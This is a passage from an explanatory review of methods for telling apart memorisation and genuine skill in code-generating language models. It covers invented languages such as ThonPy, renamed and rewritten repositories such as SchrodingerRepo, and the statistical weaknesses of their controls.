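A language that resembles Python has a smaller penalty, but a remembered Python solution is also easier to convert into it. The carry-over share is then likely to be higher, so the gap would reflect less of the benefit of memorisation. In Brainfuck, a remembered solution is probably less useful, but the penalty is so large that it hides other effects on the pass rate.

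New languages designed for practical work are another option. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) uses Gleam, which reached version 1.0 in March 2024, and MoonBit, which reached beta in June 2025. The developers of two Qwen model families do not list either language as supported, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the models had seen code in them. A new language also becomes less rare as people use it, so a test that works for one generation of models may not work for the next.

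A score of zero is weak evidence that a model has never seen a language. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests models on FORM, a system for manipulating long algebraic expressions. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program on a set of 100 tasks, and neither did any of those tested on a second set of 44. The researchers conclude that FORM is almost absent from training data. But GLM-5.3, also without documentation, solved 46.9% of a third set of 32 self-contained tasks, so it must have known some FORM. The language penalty can depend as much on the tasks as on the language.

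Tools help in these more conventional languages too. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) introduces a benchmark in Cangjie, a statically typed language unfamiliar to most models. An agent that could explore the documentation and check its code did significantly better than models that were trained further on Cangjie or automatically received relevant passages from the documentation.

### An invented language that counts from 1

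Researchers can avoid existing code altogether by inventing a language. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that list positions start at 1 instead of 0, so `[4, 9, 12][1]` gives 4 rather than 9. They asked models to work out what ThonPy programs would do and to solve HumanEval tasks in ThonPy.

This was one of 11 tasks on which they compared the usual rules with altered ones. Others included addition in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. They argue that a model with a general method should do about as well on both versions if the altered one is no harder in itself. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. These are 2023 models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

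A model might also fail because it overlooked the new rule, so Wu and colleagues gave each model a much easier test of the same rule, such as picking an item from a short ThonPy list. A model that passes this test but fails the full task understands the rule but cannot apply it reliably. The same check would be useful in any translation test, because it distinguishes misunderstanding the target language from failing to solve the task in it.

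ThonPy has a much smaller language penalty than Brainfuck because only its numbering is unfamiliar. But many remembered Python solutions still work in ThonPy. The one-line answer to the `count_above` task in the first section, for example, uses no list positions, so it works unchanged. A remembered solution fails only if it uses positions, and even then a model can recall it and adjust the numbers. A fair test should therefore compare results on tasks where the original Python solution gives wrong answers in ThonPy.

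A drop on those tasks would still have two possible causes. The model may be reciting a HumanEval solution, or it may be so used to counting from 0 that it makes the same mistake on problems it has never seen. Wu and colleagues wanted to measure reliance on familiar conditions in general, which includes both. Separating the two would again require tasks published after the model's training cutoff.

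Sharma and colleagues propose constructing a new language in future work, because it is unclear how much models have seen of existing ones. Sharma and Chopra also plan to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting in November 2026. These would provide unseen tasks for comparison, but they would help only if they were harder than the current problems, because the best models already solve all of those in Python.

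## Rewriting tasks within the same language

Even ThonPy changes one rule of Python, and a model may fail a task because of that change. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the same language and changing only a task's wording, names, layout or code. The original and rewritten tasks then need the same syntax and libraries, which removes most of the language penalty.

A smaller penalty remains, because rewritten code can be harder to work with even for a model that has memorised nothing. In the earlier algebra, this rewriting cost replaces the language penalty:

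gap = rewriting cost + (1 − t)M + E

Here the carry-over share t and the loss from faults E refer to rewriting instead of translation.

Rewriting also leaves more of a memory usable than translation does. The `count_above` task might become:

```python
def tally_over(readings: list, ceiling: int) -> int:
    """Return how many readings are higher than ceiling."""
```

A model that has memorised `return sum(1 for v in values if v > limit)` only has to change two names to solve a rewritten version of the task. The algorithm and the Python idiom stay the same, and in a bug-repair task, so do the bug and the idea behind the fix. This fits the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which reworded Python copies of HumanEval helped CodeLlama far more than copies in C.

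### Four ways to disguise a repository

Rewording the prompt may be enough to disguise a HumanEval task, but a SWE-bench task comes with a whole repository. Django's file and class names could remind a model of a fix however the issue is worded. SchrodingerRepo, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* in September 2026, therefore changes the repository as well. It has four levels:

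| Level | What changes | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wording of the issue, which a language model paraphrases and reorders | A second model looks for lost requirements, and an engineer reviews the result |
| 2 | The names of the project's own folders, files, classes and functions | Commands keep their meaning and run on the original repository |
| 3 | The order of functions and classes within a file | The project's tests |
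| 4 | The code around the bug, which an agent rewrites to do the same thing differently | The project's tests |

At level 2, a program splits each name into words and replaces each word with the same substitute each time. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, becomes `LedgerSuite`. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same, and the files on disk keep their original names. A translator changes the names in everything the agent reads, then converts the agent's commands back before they run.

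For levels 3 and 4, Chen and colleagues kept a rewritten repository only if previously passing tests still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. This ensured that the rewriting had not broken the project or accidentally fixed the bug. To save computing time, they applied these two levels only to files that the reference fix changes, so most of each repository kept its original layout and code. Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level and confirmed that both versions posed the same problem and gave equivalent information.

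Before the main test, the team ran the recall test, in which people show a model each SWE-bench Verified issue piece by piece. The model had no access to the repository, the fix or the tests, and human experts judged whether its answers contained correct details that were not in the prompt. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed evidence of leakage, and on more than 18% the model recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests.

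The 18% figure is the stronger evidence, because exact lines of a fix are hard to guess. The 65% figure appears to include tasks for which the model only named the right file or function. A programmer who knows Django could often name these from the issue alone, as in the file-finding test by Liang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues don't give a matching figure for unseen tasks, so their results don't show how often such guesses succeed.

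### Lower pass rates on SWE-bench Verified

The main test ran each task in three rewritten versions and averaged the results. The last four columns give the change in pass rate, in percentage points, when only one level was used.

| Model | Original | All levels | Gap | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 0.0 | −6.4 | −3.4 | −2.2 |
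| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 0.0 | −7.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | – | – | – | – |

Gemini's scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its larger gap is not comparable with the others. A better test of whether recall matters would be to split the full benchmark into tasks that a model could and could not recall, then compare how far its score falls on each group.

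Renaming had by far the largest effect of any single level. For DeepSeek, renaming alone lowered performance as much as all four levels together. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models, although rewording LiveCodeBench problems had been enough to remove the decline after the training cutoff. This is probably because a LiveCodeBench problem consists of its description, while an agent working on a reworded SWE-bench issue can still read all of Django's original names in the code.

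The agents also needed more actions. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek's from 46 to 100. Over 80% of the extra actions went into finding and reading code rather than editing or testing it. In one Django issue, for example, the framework overwrites a user-defined `get_FOO_display()` method. In the original repository, the agent searched the models folder for that kind of name and soon found the faulty code. In the renamed repository, where Django's `get_%s_display` had become `render_%s_label`, it explored much more widely. It submitted the same patch in both cases, but needed 217 actions in the renamed repository, compared with 37 in the original.

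In that case, the familiar names helped the agent find the bug, and without them it could make up for the loss by searching more. This may also be why DeepSeek, which explored the most, lost the fewest points. But each run was limited to 250 actions, so a longer search could turn a success into a failure even if the model had never memorised the fix.

### A weak control on newer tasks

To check whether rewriting itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. All the tasks appeared after the model's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without rewriting, so the team concludes that rewriting does not make tasks intrinsically harder.

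The two identical scores are much weaker evidence than they appear to be. On the old tasks, rewriting removed 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's successes. A 24% loss on the new tasks would be only four or five of its 19 successes, or about six if rewriting lowers the odds of success by a fixed proportion. A set of 110 tasks cannot reliably detect a loss that small. If six tasks changed result between the versions, three in each direction, the gap would be zero, but its 95% interval would run from about −4.4 to 4.4 points. That range includes the 4.1-point drop that a 24% loss would produce.

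The control is evidence against a fixed loss of 11 points, which would have left the model with about seven successes. However, a model that solves only 17% of a benchmark probably solves the easiest tasks, where unfamiliar names may matter least.

The number of actions is more informative. Rewriting raised it by 76% on the old SWE-bench tasks but by only 8% on the new ones. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model remembered the old fixes. Among the new tasks, Chen and colleagues found larger increases for those from popular, long-established repositories. The model could not have memorised fixes to issues newer than itself, so those increases more likely came from familiarity with the projects.

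Recent issues from Django and the other SWE-bench projects would make a better control. A model would know the projects equally well in both sets, and renaming would remove equally helpful names. A larger fall in score on the old issues would then be good evidence that the model had memorised them, if the two sets were equally difficult.

### What renaming takes away

A model may do worse after renaming because it no longer recognises the task, because its general knowledge of Django is harder to apply, or because the new names are less informative. Renaming `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, for example, replaces a partly descriptive name with a misleading one. SchrodingerRepo's results on SWE-bench cannot separate these causes.

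Some of the effect is almost certainly unrelated to remembered SWE-bench fixes. Chen and colleagues also tested questions about Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, three projects that are not in SWE-bench. Renaming lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 66.4, although DeepSeek's fell by less than half a point.

Measuring the cost of new names requires tasks that a model is known not to have seen. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, arranged this for TLA+, a language in which engineers describe how a system may behave so that software can check the design for errors. They replaced the names in 111 tasks with random letters and fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a different half of the tasks. Every task was therefore familiar to one copy and new to the other. They did the same with Gemma 4 31B. On the 90 tasks where they could grade what a specification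 does regardless of its names, the results in percentage points were:

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of having seen a task, original names | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Benefit of having seen a task, new names | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Cost of renaming, unseen tasks | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Cost of renaming, seen tasks | 8.2 | 4.9 |

About 55% of the benefit of memorisation survived renaming in both models. Qwen lost 8.2 points on tasks it had seen, of which 4.9 came from the new names and 3.3 from lost memory. Treating the whole drop as lost memory would overstate that loss by a factor of two and a half. The drop is close to the full 7.6-point benefit of memorisation only by coincidence.

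These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Qwen's drop in score from lost memory runs from −0.2 to 7.3 points, and Gemma's drop on unseen tasks could be zero. The probability each model assigns to the reference solution is a more precise measure. Training on a task raised this probability, and renaming removed about half of the increase in both models. That share could differ for a model whose original training data included the tasks, or for renaming that uses real words.

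Bisharat and colleagues also found that the grading method can create a gap between scores on the original and renamed tasks. The tasks come from TLA+-Bench, whose own grading requires particular names, some of which the task description never mentions. In one task, a model might have guessed the unmentioned names, `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`, from convention, but renaming changed them to `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which no model could guess. On the 90 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 10.4 points under this grading. When the grading ignored names, the score fell by only 3.1 points, with an interval that includes zero.

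SchrodingerRepo could have a milder form of this problem. SWE-bench's hidden tests sometimes require a new name that the issue does not state, as with Django's `edit_only`. An agent that bases new names on the renamed code may choose a different one and fail the tests.

Direct evidence also shows that names can trigger recall. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes an experiment in which models predicted what familiar benchmark functions would return for new inputs. The models sometimes gave the correct answer for the original input instead. Hiding the names made this mistake much rarer and often eliminated it. Less informative names could explain a fall in correct answers, but they do not so easily explain why models would stop repeating the original answer.

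*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) examines whether rewriting code reduces repair performance more when the original is more predictable to the model, as measured by negative log-likelihood. A larger drop on predictable code would be consistent with memorisation. But predictable code may also have the most conventional names, so renaming could remove more useful information from it.

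### When rewriting makes the task harder

The 2025 study by Guan and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the kind of change. They tested ten models on predicting the output of CRUXEval's short Python functions. One change renamed the variables, and another replaced constants with arithmetic expressions, such as `7 - 2` for 5. For DeepSeek V3, renaming lowered the score from 65.8% to 63.9% or 63.0%, depending on the new names, while replacing constants lowered it to 46.7%. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, although the StarCoder2 models lost more from renaming.

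The large effect of replacing constants may be overstated. The score for each kind of change covers only the tasks to which it could apply, which was 785 of the 800 tasks for renaming but only 455 for replacing constants. The original scores appear to cover all 800. If functions with constants were already harder than the rest, part of the drop comes from comparing different sets of tasks.

The scores for combined changes support this explanation. DeepSeek V3 scored 52.2% when Guan and colleagues replaced constants, renamed variables and complicated the conditions, 5.5 points higher than when they only replaced constants. Every other model outside the StarCoder2 family also scored higher with the combined changes. Renaming variables and complicating conditions should not make a function easier to follow, so the combined changes probably applied to an easier set of tasks. A fair comparison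 would use each model's original score on the same tasks.

*CodeMorph* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the same 100 files before and after rewriting. The files were in five languages and came from the Stack, which StarCoder had trained on. GPT-4o applied up to 15 rounds of changes, such as splitting conditions, converting loops and adding code that never runs. A search algorithm favoured kinds of change that made the code least like the original. Three other models voted on whether the behaviour was still the same, and people checked the results.

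StarCoder then had to fill in one, three or five missing lines. Its accuracy fell by an average of 24.7 percentage points. For single lines of Python, it completed 16 of 20 files correctly before rewriting and 7 afterwards. It completed 12 when the changes were chosen at random, so heavier rewriting lowered accuracy more. In a pilot experiment with only one change per file, accuracy was about 94%.

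StarCoder had trained on the original files, but this does not show that its performance fell because it could no longer recall them. Code full of unused variables and loops that never run is harder to continue whether or not a model has seen the original. Rao and colleagues did not apply the same changes to files StarCoder had not seen, which would have measured this added difficulty. Some changes made the task easier. When a rewrite moved a complicated condition into a separate function, StarCoder only had to call the function instead of writing out the condition.

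*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents reason across files by spreading the information in SWE-bench Verified repositories more widely. It routes imports through chains of four extra files, moves constants into separate data files, and places decoys next to the file that needs fixing. The average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 5 to 13.

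Li and colleagues confirmed that the existing tests still passed and that the reference fix still worked. These checks show that a rewritten program behaves the same, but not that it is equally easy to repair. The 17-point fall is larger than any in SchrodingerRepo, but decoys and indirect imports would also slow down a programmer who had never seen the projects. In a related task, agents had to restore a missing link in one of the import chains. GPT-5 succeeded 11% of the time, but 82% when the prompt explained how the repositories had changed, so most of its difficulty was in understanding the new structure.

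Changing only the issue can also make a task harder. *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) rewords issues to test agents under more realistic conditions. Real users may give less detail than a formal bug report contains. If the new version leaves details out, a lower score is partly due to the missing information. SchrodingerRepo's rewording was meant to keep every requirement, which may be why it had so little effect.

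### A null result from light rewriting

Rewriting does not always lower scores. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, tested seven models on adding logging statements, which record what a program is doing. They took 744 cases in six languages from the histories of public projects and made small changes to the surrounding code, such as adding brackets, removing comments or writing 1024 as `0x400`. They did not change any names, the code most relevant to the logging statement, or the statement itself.

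The average overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by −0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 0.006. It fell by 0.037 in Python and rose by 0.016 in C++. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models' scores probably did not depend mainly on remembering the exact text of the code.

That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. A model that recognises a function by its name would still recognise it after these changes, so the carry-over share could be close to 100%. In 119 of the cases, the code stayed the same because no suitable change was available, which slightly dilutes any effect. The result is more useful as a sign that light rewriting adds little difficulty. If a model's score fell sharply after changes this small, a more plausible cause than extra difficulty would be that the model could no longer rely on memorised solutions.

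### Rewriting compared with translation

Renaming removes the words that might trigger recall, but a model that still recognises the task can reuse the remembered code with few changes. Translation makes that code unusable as it stands, but usually keeps the English description, which may trigger recall of the algorithm. Rewriting also adds difficulty through less helpful names or more tangled code, while translation adds it through an unfamiliar language.

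Figures from the earlier experiments give a rough estimate of how this affects the gap. The example assumes that memorisation adds 10 points to a model's original score. For renaming, it uses the 55% carry-over share and the average drop in score on unseen tasks from *ALIAS*. For translation, it uses CodeLlama's 19% share and the average drops of nine Qwen3 models on new Multi-LCB tasks.

| Change | Cost without memorisation | Lost memory | Gap | Part of gap from lost memory |
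|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 60% |
| Python to Java | 3 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 73% |
| Python to Rust | 17 | 8.1 | 25.1 | 32% |

Translation into a language that the model knows well could therefore be at least as informative as rewriting. Translation into a language it knows less well gives a larger gap, but one that is less informative about memory. The 19% is a very rough estimate. If half the benefit carried over from Python to Java, lost memory would account for 5 of the 8 points, about the same proportion as for renaming.

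Both methods can also miss memorisation, because a rewritten bug has the same fix as the original and a model may have seen a public Java solution to a Python exercise. SchrodingerRepo can produce a new version of each repository from a random seed on each run, so a model cannot have memorised that exact version, but it may still have memorised the original fix.

A short exercise can be translated into another language with little change, but a Django bug has no natural Java counterpart, so rewriting within Python is more practical for SWE-bench. Where both methods are possible, researchers could use them on the same set of tasks, some from before the model's training cutoff and some from after. A model that is weak at Java would score lower only on the translated tasks, and confusing new names would lower its score only on the rewritten ones. If scores fell more on the old tasks than on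 equally difficult new ones under both methods, neither weak Java nor confusing names would explain the difference well.
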